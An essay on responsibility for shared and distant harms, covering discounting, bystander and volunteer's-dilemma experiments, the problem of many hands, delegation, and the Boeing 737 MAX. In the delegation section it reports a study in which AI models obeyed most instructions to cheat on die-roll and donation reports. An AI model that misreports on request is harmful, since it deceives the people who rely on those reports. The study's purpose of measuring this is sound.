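At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a loss of 1,000 in 50 years counts as 1,000/1.05⁵⁰, or about 87, today. Someone using this rate would accept a gain of 100 now in return for causing the loss. At a rate below about 4.7 percent, they would refuse. A firm that demands a 15 percent return on its investments, and applies the same rate to harm, would count the loss as less than 1.

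The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) describes an experiment by Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues on how delay affects cooperation within groups. Each player in a group of six received 40 euros and could contribute to a climate campaign over ten rounds. If the group gave at least 120 euros, it secured another 45 euros for each member. If it gave less, there was a 90 percent chance of losing that money. Some groups would get the money the next day and others after seven weeks. For a third set, the experimenters would spend it on planting oak trees, which would benefit people decades later.

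| When the reward would come | Groups that reached 120 euros | Average given by a group |
|---|---|---|
| Next day | 7 of 10 | 108 euros |
| After seven weeks | 4 of 10 | 83 euros |
| Oak trees | 0 of 11 | 57 euros |

Waiting seven weeks seems to have reduced cooperation, but there were few groups. Even if delay had no effect, a gap of seven successes to four, or wider, would appear by chance more than a third of the time.

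Using the money for oak trees removed the players' personal reward as well as lengthening the delay, so the fall to zero successes reflects both changes. When the money came back to the players, six who gave 20 euros each would end up with 65 euros each, while six who gave nothing could expect 44.50 each. Selfish players who trusted one another would therefore reach the target, much as in a stag hunt. With the trees, a player who gave 20 euros ended up with 20 euros less, so a selfish player would give nothing.

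Groups nevertheless gave nearly half the target for the sake of the trees. Jacquet adds in Edge's *DELAYED GRATIFICATION HURTS CLIMATE CHANGE COOPERATION* that one group reached 116 euros. She found this somewhat encouraging because the players were anonymous and could not reward or punish one another.

### When a few people can use up the future

In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) studied what happens when the people who would suffer can't retaliate. Five players formed a "generation" and shared a pool of 100 units, from which each could take up to 20. If they took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for another group of five; otherwise, every later group got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 percent chance that another would follow. Since a player's own group lost nothing by emptying the pool, a selfish player would take 20.

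About 68 percent of people took 10 units or less, their fair share or below it. Yet only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation had refilled, and none survived to the fourth. A single greedy player can ruin the pool when the other four take exactly their share. If 68 percent of people are cooperators and groups form by chance, only about 15 percent of five-person groups will be all cooperators. The share of pools that refilled was slightly higher, presumably because some players took less than their share.

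Voting protected the pool in another 20 games, in which each player voted for an amount and everyone received the median, the middle of the five votes. All 20 pools survived in every generation. The rule needs only three cooperators in a group, and about 81 percent of groups would have them if 68 percent of players cooperated, as before. But the share of cooperators also rose to 88 percent, at which almost 99 percent of groups would have enough. Hauser and colleagues think some players had taken too much only because they feared that others would, and that a binding vote removed this fear.

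The protection disappeared when the vote bound only three of the five players. In simulations based on the players' decisions, 1.5 percent of pools lasted 15 generations under this rule, compared with 84 percent when the vote bound everyone. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) found in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* that voting also works when players don't know exactly how much they can safely take. Those conditions are closer to a technology race, where nobody knows how fast they can safely go.

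In *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026) asked whether such failures come from indifference to later people or from conflict among those alive now. They let some players decide alone for a whole generation and put others in groups of three. In the first generation, 97.8 percent of the lone players took no more than half of what they could, compared with 69.9 percent of those in groups. If decisions were independent, the resource would last an average of 4.7 out of five generations with lone players and 1.7 with groups. Simulations using the actual amounts people took gave higher survival, because some people took far less than their share to make up for others.

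These results cast doubt on the idea that people neglect the future because they don't care about it, since the lone players gave up money for people who could never repay them. In groups, some players may have doubted that their restraint would achieve anything, while others may have told themselves that the rest of the group would save the resource. Bayle and colleagues consider both explanations but can't say how common each is.

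The "future" in their game was also not very distant, because later generations were other participants in the same experiment, who differed from the players mainly in their randomly assigned order. The game shows that people will sacrifice something for successors who can't reciprocate, but it can't show that they would do as much for people born in a hundred years.

Researchers have also tried to make later groups seem closer. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021), players had a 50 percent chance of passing the resource on to themselves. Cooperation rose, though not when the players also heard recordings of people chatting, which may have made the group seem large. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* describes a game by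 Kamijo and others in which groups of three did more for their successors when one member had the task of speaking for those successors. A personal stake gives selfish players a reason to hold back that a spokesperson cannot, because a spokesperson can only appeal to a concern that the group already has.

### Whether distance should matter

These experiments can't settle whether people are right to give less weight to distant victims. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that they are not. He held that a person who can prevent something very bad, without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, ought to do so. Someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond, for example, ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. The principle makes no exception for distance, so it applies equally to a child starving on another continent.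 Singer accepted that people may know better how to help someone nearby, but he thought aid organisations could largely overcome this practical problem.

Frances Kamm replied, most fully in *Intricate Ethics* (2007), that Singer's examples can't isolate the effect of distance because they differ in too many other ways. One passer-by can save the child in the pond once and for all, while famine has many victims and many possible rescuers, and the need continues after each donation. So she built pairs of cases that differ only in distance. In one pair, a traveller is the only person who knows that a child is drowning, and can save the child only by putting 500 dollars into a machine that triggers a rescue. The child is nearby in one case and far away in the other. Kamm judges that the duty to pay is stronger when the child is near. She adds that a single pair of cases in which distance made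 no difference wouldn't refute her, since distance might still matter in others.

Kamm's argument depends heavily on that judgement about the matched cases, and Nagel and Waldmann's participants didn't share it when they considered similar cases. Kamm could answer that careful reflection on a case is better evidence than a survey, but she would then need to explain why nearness should matter. She suggests, roughly, that people who may give special weight to their own lives also have a special responsibility for what happens around them. Singer can reply, even to those who share her intuition, that evolution would have produced it in people who could only help those nearby, whether or not it was correct.

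This dispute is about the duty to help. Even if Kamm is right that a traveller may do less to help a distant child, it doesn't follow that distance makes injuring the child more permissible. An engineer who releases a dangerous product is more like someone who pushes a child into the pond than someone who walks past, so Kamm's argument doesn't excuse her.

Distance in time raises a similar question about how much to discount the future. Economists often write the discount rate as *r* = ρ + η*g*, where *g* is the growth rate of income, η measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, and ρ is the pure rate of time preference, which gives later benefits and harms less weight only because they are later. If ρ is 1 percent, η is 2 and *g* is 2 percent, the discount rate is 5 percent. There is a reasonable case for the growth term, η*g*, when the loss is money, because richer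 descendants will miss it less. That case is much weaker when the loss is a life, since a death is no less bad when the survivors are rich.

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that ρ should be zero, because a harm's date matters no more in itself than its distance in miles. If a future harm may never happen, he argued, people should discount for that uncertainty directly, since it doesn't grow at a fixed rate every year. The engineer already accounted for uncertainty when she put the chance of a disaster at 2 percent. If she also discounts the disaster for being uncertain and far off, she counts the same doubt twice.

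## What happens when many people could prevent a harm

Suppose the engineer finds a specific fault in the laboratory's product, and thirty of her colleagues have seen the same test results. Any of them could report it. In simpler situations of this kind, psychologists have found that a person is less likely to help when others could help too, a pattern called the bystander effect.

The research began after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. The *New York Times* reported that 38 neighbours had watched and done nothing, but Kopányi-Peuker notes in *Yes, I'll do it* (2018) that there is no evidence that so many witnesses failed to act.

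### The seizure experiment

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) describes an experiment in which students were invited to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. Each student sat alone in a small room, supposedly to spare everyone embarrassment. The experimenter said he would not be listening, and only one microphone worked at a time. Each session had only one real participant, and all the other voices were recordings.

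The first man to speak mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn, he began to stammer, asked for help, said he was going to die, choked and went quiet. The intercom cut him off after 125 seconds. The participant could not talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing, but an assistant was sitting at the end of the corridor. Darley and Latané timed how long the participant took to leave the room, and ended the session after six minutes if nobody came out.

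| Other listeners, as the participant believed | Participants | Reported the seizure before the cut-off | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

In Darley and Latané's experiment, everyone who thought they were the only listener eventually went for help, compared with 62 percent of those who thought four others were listening. Many of those who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the man they had heard was all right, so they didn't seem indifferent. Darley and Latané had the impression that these participants had never decided against helping and were still torn. Participants also said that the other listeners hadn't affected what they did, so people may not notice the effect in themselves.

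The man's chance of getting help hardly changed with the number of listeners. If each of n listeners independently reports the seizure with probability P, the chance that somebody reports it is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. Using the rates in the table, that is 85 percent with one listener, 86 percent with two and 84 percent with five. But help would have come later with five. Within 45 seconds, a single listener would have gone for help about half the time, while none of the five would have.

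### Other reasons for doing nothing

Diffusion of responsibility is one of three causes that psychologists usually give for the bystander effect, according to *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020). Another is pluralistic ignorance, in which people look to one another to judge whether anything is wrong. Because each keeps a calm face while deciding, they all conclude that there is no emergency. The third is evaluation apprehension, the fear of looking foolish over a false alarm.

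In another experiment from 1968, Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. When participants were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent when they sat with two confederates who ignored it. Pluralistic ignorance can't explain the seizure results, because those participants couldn't see or hear how anyone else reacted. Embarrassment may have played some part. Participants may also have assumed that another listener had already gone for help, which would have given them no reason to get up even if they felt just as responsible.

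In a laboratory game designed by Campos-Mercade, one player steadily lost money until a bystander paid a fixed cost to stop the loss, and everyone knew exactly how much help the victim needed. Most bystanders who were alone paid immediately. When there were two, most of those who helped waited several seconds first, and with four they waited even longer. Bystanders in larger groups were also less likely to help at all. Campos-Mercade argues that a weaker sense of responsibility could explain why people don't help but not why they help late, since waiting only makes the victim poorer if the bystander means to pay anyway. Waiting does make sense for a bystander who is free-riding, hoping that someone else will pay first.

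This seems right for a calm decision about small sums. It is less convincing for the seizure, where the participants who hesitated were frightened and unsure what to do.

### Danger, and what the victim can expect

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined decades of experiments in *The Bystander-Effect* and found that the effect shrinks when the situation is dangerous. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, described in The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50 percent of participants who were alone went to help her, but only 6 percent of those with company did. When he was large and brutal, 44 percent of those who were alone and 40 percent of those with company went to help.

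This is plausibly because an obvious danger leaves little doubt that somebody needs help, and because other bystanders become useful allies against an attacker. Neither reason applies to the engineer. A 2 percent chance of a disaster some years from now may be far more serious than a street fight, but it doesn't look like an emergency, and her colleagues will probably seem calm.

Evidence from real public conflicts is more encouraging than the early experiments. *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, examined security-camera footage of 219 conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9 percent of them, at least one bystander intervened, for example by making calming gestures, pulling an aggressor away or consoling the victim. The odds that someone would intervene were 1.1 times as high with each additional bystander.

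In the footage that Philpot and colleagues studied, about 16 bystanders were present on average and nearly four intervened, so most people still stood by. The footage had no sound, so the count leaves out anyone who only shouted or phoned the police. It also came from inner-city areas with many bars, which may not be typical. The researchers didn't test whether each person would have been more likely to intervene if alone. Their finding is compatible with the bystander effect, since a crowd can contain more helpers even if each member is less likely to help.

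Whether a victim is better off with a group or a lone bystander seems to depend on what share of people are willing to help. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, reanalysed 80 of the studies that Fischer and colleagues had collected. The victim had a better chance of getting help from a group in 48 of them and from one person in 32. The lone bystander tended to do better when more than about 80 percent of people would help if alone. Extra people mostly give each other a reason to wait if nearly everyone is willing to help. But if few are willing, a larger group is more likely to include one of them, and that person knows not to rely on the others.

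Campos-Mercade tested this explanation. He first found out which participants would pay 3 euros so that a stranger received 5, when nobody else could pay. Later he told participants whether most of their group had paid. Those who had paid were less likely to pay again when they knew that most of their group had paid too.

### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this kind of situation as a game. Each of n people can volunteer, at a cost c, to secure a benefit worth b to everyone, where b is greater than c. One volunteer is enough. Anyone who volunteers gets b − c for certain, while anyone who abstains gets b if somebody else volunteers and nothing otherwise.

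Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the best choice here depends on what the others do: a person should act only if no one else will. With n people, there are n equilibria in which exactly one acts, but strangers who can't talk have no way to settle who it should be. The remaining possibility is an equilibrium in which everyone abstains with the same probability q.

People will leave the matter to chance only if paying and abstaining are worth the same to them. The probability that all n − 1 others abstain is q^(n−1), so abstaining is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. Setting this equal to the value of paying gives

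b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)),

so q^(n−1) = c/b, and therefore

q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

Nobody acts if all n people abstain, which happens with probability

qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If acting costs a fifth of what it is worth to each person, so that c/b is 0.2, the results are as follows.

| People who could act | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
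| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 50 | 3% | 19% |

In this equilibrium, each person is less likely to act in a larger group, and the extra people can't make up for it. People will act regularly only if there is a real risk that all the others abstain, and that risk has to equal c/b, or 20 percent, however large the group is. The chance that nobody acts is this 20 percent multiplied by the person's own chance of abstaining, so it rises toward 20 percent as the group grows and each person becomes almost certain to abstain.

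This result does not require moral weakness, because the benefit b can include how much a person cares about strangers. Suppose fifty engineers each care five times as much about preventing an injury as about the trouble of reporting a fault. Any of them would certainly report it if she were the only one who knew. When all fifty know about it, the fault goes unreported almost one time in five, even if none of them feels less responsible than she would alone. They could avoid this by choosing one person to report faults. That person would get b − c, which is everyone's average payoff without the arrangement, and the others would get b.

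People in laboratory experiments do better than the equilibrium predicts. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) confirmed that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but found that larger groups ended up without a volunteer less often, the opposite of the prediction. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people play the game once, in groups of between 3 and about 100, for a benefit of 10 euros each. When volunteering cost 5 euros, 31 percent volunteered in groups of three. In the single group of 103 people, 21 percent did, although the equilibrium rate is below 1 percent. Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer, while a third of the groups of three had none.

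One explanation is that some people volunteer regardless of the odds, out of generosity or by mistake, and a large group will nearly always contain a few of them. If one person in five volunteers this way, the chance that a group of 15 has none is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5 percent. Goeree and colleagues got a similar result by adding random noise to the players' choices in their model.

### Eight people and eight mice

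Large groups have this advantage only when one person's act is enough to prevent the harm. When one person is enough to cause it, a larger group makes things worse. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) studied such a case with real consequences in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. They let 124 people in Bonn choose between taking 10 euros, in which case the experimenters would gas a healthy young mouse, and taking nothing, in which case the mouse would live for about two more years. Participants first watched a video of mice being gassed. Another 128 people faced the same choice in groups of eight, without knowing what the others chose, but eight mice would die if even one member took the money. Participants learned only afterwards that the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died.

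Of those who decided alone, 46.0 percent took the money. In the groups, 58.6 percent did, and all the mice in all 16 groups died. The deaths follow almost entirely from the rule that all eight people had to refuse for the mice to survive. Even if people in groups had behaved like those who decided alone, the chance that all eight would refuse would have been 0.54⁸, or less than 1 percent. The evidence that deciding in a group affects behaviour is the difference of 12.6 percentage points, which is only just statistically significant.

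Falk and colleagues also asked group members how likely it was that all seven others had refused, which is the probability p of being pivotal. Let m be how much the death of the eight mice matters to a person, in units of 10 euros. Refusing is worth −(1 − p)m on average, because the mice die anyway unless all the others refuse. Taking the money is worth 1 − m, so it is better than refusing when m is less than 1/p. The median answer was 10 percent, and at that probability someone who would give up 90 euros to save the mice does better by taking the 10.

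Participants who thought they were less likely to be pivotal took the money more often. Part of this link could arise because people who would take the money anyway assume that others would too. Nearly everyone overestimated their chance of being pivotal. Only 41.4 percent refused the money, so the chance that seven others would all refuse was about 0.2 percent. Accurate beliefs would probably have led more people to take the money.

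A second experiment supports this. Participants chose between 10 euros for themselves and 15 euros for a charity that helps children with cancer. In the groups, the charity received 120 euros if all eight members gave up their money, and nothing otherwise. Among people deciding alone, 39.7 percent kept the money, compared with 58.3 percent in groups. When the groups chose again after learning that the donation had failed, their share rose to 70.8 percent, while the share among people deciding alone barely changed. The participants' beliefs don't seem to have been mere excuses, because observers with nothing at stake made similar guesses on average.

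Not everyone reasons this way. Of the people in the mouse groups who were certain their own choice wouldn't change the outcome, 17.9 percent refused the money anyway. Campos-Mercade also cites an experiment by Bartling and Özdemir on donations for leprosy surgery in India. They found no drop in donations when people decided in groups, and suggested that a strong enough social norm can stop people from acting on the argument that someone else would do the harm anyway.

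### Warning and stopping

Warning the public about a danger is more like the volunteer's dilemma, because one firm is enough, while stopping a race is more like the choice about the mice, because every firm has to stop. Suppose each of four firms is 60 percent likely to do the careful thing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gives a warning is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97 percent. The chance that all four stop is 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent. If a single firm that carries on can cause the disaster, firms this careful will almost certainly warn the public but will usually fail to prevent the disaster.

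The logic of the volunteer's dilemma should apply inside a firm, since it depends only on what each person stands to gain or lose. The good record of large groups in the laboratory is less likely to carry over, because it relies on people making up their minds separately. Colleagues share managers, confidentiality agreements and sources of information, so whatever keeps one of them silent may keep them all silent. An engineer who goes public also risks more than the bystanders in these studies, since she may lose her career. The students in the seizure experiment only had to walk down a corridor, and *Cross-National CCTV Footage Shows Low Victimization Risk for Bystander Interveners* (Liebst, Philpot and colleagues, 2020) found that even people who step into street fights face a low risk of injury.

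On the other hand, she has weeks to think, and she can ask her colleagues whether anyone has reported the fault. She and her colleagues can also share the burden by speaking together, as the 1,200 employees who signed the statement on slowing development did. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) examines a version of the game in which the cost of volunteering falls as more people volunteer. If the initial cost is low enough, a larger group can be more likely to act, even in equilibrium.

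Campos-Mercade suggests that a group of witnesses is more likely than a single witness to report malpractice where few employees are willing to risk retaliation, and less likely where most are. If so, a firm that recruits unusually conscientious people may need to be especially clear about whose job it is to speak up. He has no data from firms, though, and a single report may not be enough if managers can ignore it.

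Participants in the mouse experiment chose once, in private, and couldn't make agreements or respond to one another. Firms in a race can do both, which could make stopping easier. But seeing what others do can also make restraint less likely. In a version of the charity experiment where group members chose in turn, about 95 percent kept the money once they knew that somebody before them had already destroyed the donation. A firm whose rival has publicly committed to racing is in a similar position.

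The harm in the experiment was also all or nothing, since eight mice died whether one person took the money or all eight did. But if each firm's product adds its own danger, a firm can remove its share of the danger by stopping, even if its three rivals continue.

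## How organisations divide responsibility

Suppose the laboratory product injures one of its users. A tester at the engineer's firm knew that the software sometimes mislabelled chemicals, but she believed that a person checked every label. Another team had removed that check to save time, because its members believed the labels were reliable. The manager who approved the release had read a summary from each team, but neither mentioned the other team's work. None of them intended harm or knew how dangerous the product was, yet the firm as a whole had all the information it needed to prevent the injury.

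In governments, so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. The political theorist Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. Diffusion of responsibility instead concerns how responsible people feel, which may not match how much they are to blame. A bystander who could easily have called for help may be to blame and feel nothing, and people can feel terrible about outcomes that were not their fault.

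People usually blame someone for a harm only if that person contributed to it, knew or should have known about the danger, and could have acted differently. They blame the person more if the harm was intended. In a large organisation, one employee may know about the danger while another has the power to act, and there may be nobody who intends the harm.

Thompson thought that two common answers, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming the whole organisation, both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each official had caused and whether they had acted willingly, and then to examine the excuses one at a time. Ignorance may excuse the tester, for example, but it hardly excuses a manager whose job was to ask how the two changes would work together. Such an inquiry will sometimes find a culprit, but it may also find five people who were each slightly careless and whose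 faults seem minor compared with the injury.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) recounts the four barriers to accountability she described: many hands, treating software errors as inevitable so that nobody has to answer for them, blaming the computer itself, and companies claiming to own software while refusing liability for what it does. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s. Its software had errors, but its makers had also left out hardware that could have stopped the overdoses, so blaming only the programmer would have missed much of the cause.

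### Can a firm be to blame when its members are not?

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) that a group can be responsible for something even when its members are not fully responsible for it. His argument relies on a puzzle about voting. Suppose a firm's safety board will release a product only if the tests are adequate, the customers are competent and the emergency shutdown is reliable. The board votes on each condition separately.

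| | Tests adequate? | Customers competent? | Shutdown reliable? | Own view of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chemist** | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| **Lawyer** | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| **Programmer** | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Each member voted honestly, but all three conditions pass, so the board releases a product that every member thinks it should hold back. Pettit would say that the board itself made a judgement that none of its members made, and that people can fairly hold the board responsible for it.

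A critic can reply that the members are still responsible for the procedure, because they could have noticed the result and taken a final vote, and somebody chose a rule that didn't require one. This reply works well for a board of three, but less well for a firm of six hundred whose procedures developed over many years under managers who have since left.

Critics also ask how anyone can blame a group for harm that only a few members directly caused without being unjust to the rest, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*. The philosopher Joel Feinberg used the term "vicarious liability" for punishing a whole group for the wrongdoing of a few. Such punishment conflicts with the ideal that people should answer only for their own faults, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*.

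A firm can be to blame even if some of its employees are not. Blaming the firm is also useful because the firm can change its procedures and compensate the injured when no single employee could. Managers may welcome this as a way to avoid questions about themselves, so a finding against the firm shouldn't end the inquiry into what individuals knew.

### Delegating a selfish decision

Organisations also let people choose who will make an unpleasant decision. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants who wanted to keep the money could hire an agent who shared little, without having to ask for anything selfish.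 Agents could feel that they were only doing what their employer wanted.

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether delegation also protects people from punishment. Each group had a decision-maker, a deputy and two recipients. An equal split gave all four people 5 points, while an unequal split gave 9 each to the decision-maker and the deputy and 1 to each recipient. The decision-maker could choose the split or leave the choice to the deputy. One recipient could then pay a point to take away up to 7 points from the others. In another version, the decision-maker could delegate to a computerised die, which had a 40 percent chance of choosing the unequal split.

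| How the unequal split came about | Taken from decision-maker | Taken from deputy |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The deputy chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The die chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a deputy removed more than two-thirds of the decision-maker's punishment. Even letting a die decide shifted some of the blame, although everyone knew that the decision-maker had chosen to use it. People seem to have delegated partly to avoid punishment, since 56 percent did so when recipients could punish, compared with 17 percent when recipients couldn't punish anyone. When people played repeatedly, they delegated more often in later rounds, but recipients didn't start punishing them more for it.

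Delegation did not make the unequal split more common in this experiment. When recipients could punish, the unequal split occurred in 38 percent of groups that could not delegate and 39 percent of groups that could. Most deputies chose the equal split. Participants in the experiments by Hamman and colleagues could choose among agents, which probably explains much of the difference in results. Delegation is more dangerous when people can look for someone willing to do what they would rather not do themselves.

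Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern of punishment by measuring how much each person's choice raised the probability of the unequal split. Before anyone chose, the probability was about 39 percent. The decision-maker's choice to delegate raised it to 40 percent, and the deputy's choice then raised it to 100 percent. By this measure, the decision-maker had about 2 percent of the responsibility.

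However, the decision-maker could have guaranteed an equal split. Compared with that choice, delegating raised the probability of an unequal split from zero to 40 percent, so the decision-maker's share of responsibility was 40 percent. Measuring responsibility against what people usually do therefore understates the responsibility of anyone who works where most people behave badly.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied delegation to machines. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could gain by exaggerating. Some reported the rolls themselves and others had a machine do it. The share who were honest depended on how they instructed the machine:

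| How the rolls were reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| By the participant | about 95% |
| By a machine following the participant's explicit rules | about 75% |
| By a machine trained on examples the participant picked | about 50% |
| By a machine given a goal, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Honesty fell most when participants could get the machine to cheat without telling it how. A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, had similar results. But the setting for the machine's goal had five steps between accuracy and profit, so some participants may have seen a middle step as a reasonable compromise rather than a lie. Cheating on the die-roll task also had no obvious victim.

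The researchers then asked people to write instructions in ordinary language for human and AI agents. They found no evidence that people asked AI agents to cheat more often than they asked humans to. In a similar task where cheating reduced a donation to the Red Cross, the difference was small. On average, people told human agents to declare 85.0 percent of their income and AI agents to declare 82.9 percent.

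The human and AI agents differed much more. Human agents obeyed only about 25 to 40 percent of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models obeyed about 95 percent in the die-roll task and 60 percent in the donation task. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of each instruction, reduced cheating more than a general reminder to be honest.

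These results suggest that dividing work among people spreads the blame but also means that more people can refuse. A firm that replaces its staff with obedient software may lose that protection while its managers still escape some of the blame. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2022) summarises a study in which people held a biased decision-maker less responsible if an AI system had contributed to the decision. A human adviser had about the same effect.

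### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The US House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) drew on two dozen official interviews and an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, its regulator and others.

The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS forced the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

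Different people knew about different parts of the danger. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing didn't give the test result to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and no rule required it to. The FAA let some Boeing employees check the company's designs on the agency's behalf. In 2016, one of them raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, but he didn't pass them on to the FAA. Most MAX pilots didn't know MCAS existed.

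The day before the first crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. An extra pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening, and the crew saved the plane by using switches to cut the power that MCAS was using. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew didn't know about the remedy.

Innocent people each knowing too little explains only part of this case. The House Transportation Committee also accuses Boeing of concealment, and its evidence includes a 2013 email describing a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid stricter certification and more pilot training. One of the employees who represented the FAA agreed to the plan. People in an organisation can therefore create ignorance by withholding information, and those who do so can't fairly use the resulting confusion as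 an excuse.

The evidence about competition is less direct. The House Transportation Committee, citing the *New York Times*, describes "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete with Airbus's new A320neo, and it also describes efforts to cut costs and keep to the schedule. The committee's Democratic staff judged that these goals endangered passengers in several instances. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that certification had followed the rules, and the staff replied that the rules must then be badly flawed.

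The records do not establish that the race with Airbus caused the crashes, as some commentators say, because they do not show whether Boeing would have designed MCAS differently without a rival. They also do not show that employees kept quiet because they felt less responsible. People who expect to be ignored or punished may stay silent even if they feel fully responsible. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff, 49 percent of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34 percent gave fear of retribution as a reason for not reporting problems.

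### When a role is an excuse

Someone who admits to knowing about a danger may still say taking the risk was part of the job. The philosopher Arthur Applbaum examines this defence in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999). Lawyers, managers and politicians often claim that their roles allow them to deceive or harm people in ways that would otherwise be wrong. Applbaum compares them with Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served the king until the French Revolution, then executed him and members of one defeated faction after another. Sanson could say he was only doing his job, but few people would accept that as a justification.

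Applbaum concludes that a role ordinarily can't make a wrong act permissible. His argument suggests describing the act without its professional label, so that "zealous advocacy", for instance, becomes misleading a jury, and then asking whether the reasons for having the role justify that particular act to the people it harms. The rules of boxing, for example, allow a boxer to hit an opponent who agreed to the fight, but not a spectator.

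A firm that takes customers from a rival can often pass this test, because the rival chose to compete under the same rules and competition tends to give the public better products. A firm that releases a dangerous product to stay ahead has a much weaker case, because the people it endangers never agreed to take part. The opposing lawyer and the judge can correct one side's excesses in court, but in a technology race a rival's dangerous product adds to the danger. The firm might answer that the public also gains from getting the technology sooner. That could justify some risk, but the firm would have to show that the gain was worth it to those who might be hurt, and having competitors doesn't show that.

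*Excuses, excuses* (2025) draws on Applbaum, Thompson and Nissenbaum to argue that AI developers have been wrongly overlooked as moral agents. It cites studies in which developers described themselves as responsible for more than their jobs required. But they had no strong professional community with which to examine their choices, and their workplaces often made it hard to act on their views. If these accounts are accurate, developers lack support more than they lack conscience, though they may have described themselves too favourably to researchers.

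An engineer who knows about a serious fault can't excuse its release by saying that her job was to ship the product. An engineer who didn't know has a good excuse if her managers hid the test results from her, but a poor one if she suspected a problem and chose not to ask.

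## The argument that one's own part makes no difference

An engineer who worked on a dangerous product might say that her part in it made no difference. She could mean that her share of the work was too small to matter, or that somebody else would have done it if she had refused. Glover (1975) separated these claims in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, and they need different answers. Many small contributions can add up to a dangerous product even if nobody would replace a worker who left. A worker with a rare skill may contribute a great deal and still change nothing by refusing, if someone equally skilled would take the job.

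### Shares too small to notice

Glover tests the claim about small shares with a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village of a hundred people. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The bandits then have moral doubts, so on the next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. Each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, because no villager would notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when harm comes in degrees, an act with an unnoticeable effect still counts as a fraction of the harm, so if it takes a hundred such acts to make a noticeable difference, each does a hundredth of the damage.

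Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a harsher version. A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns a switch a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference made by any single turn, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer just as much, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks each of these "harmless torturers" acts as wrongly as before.

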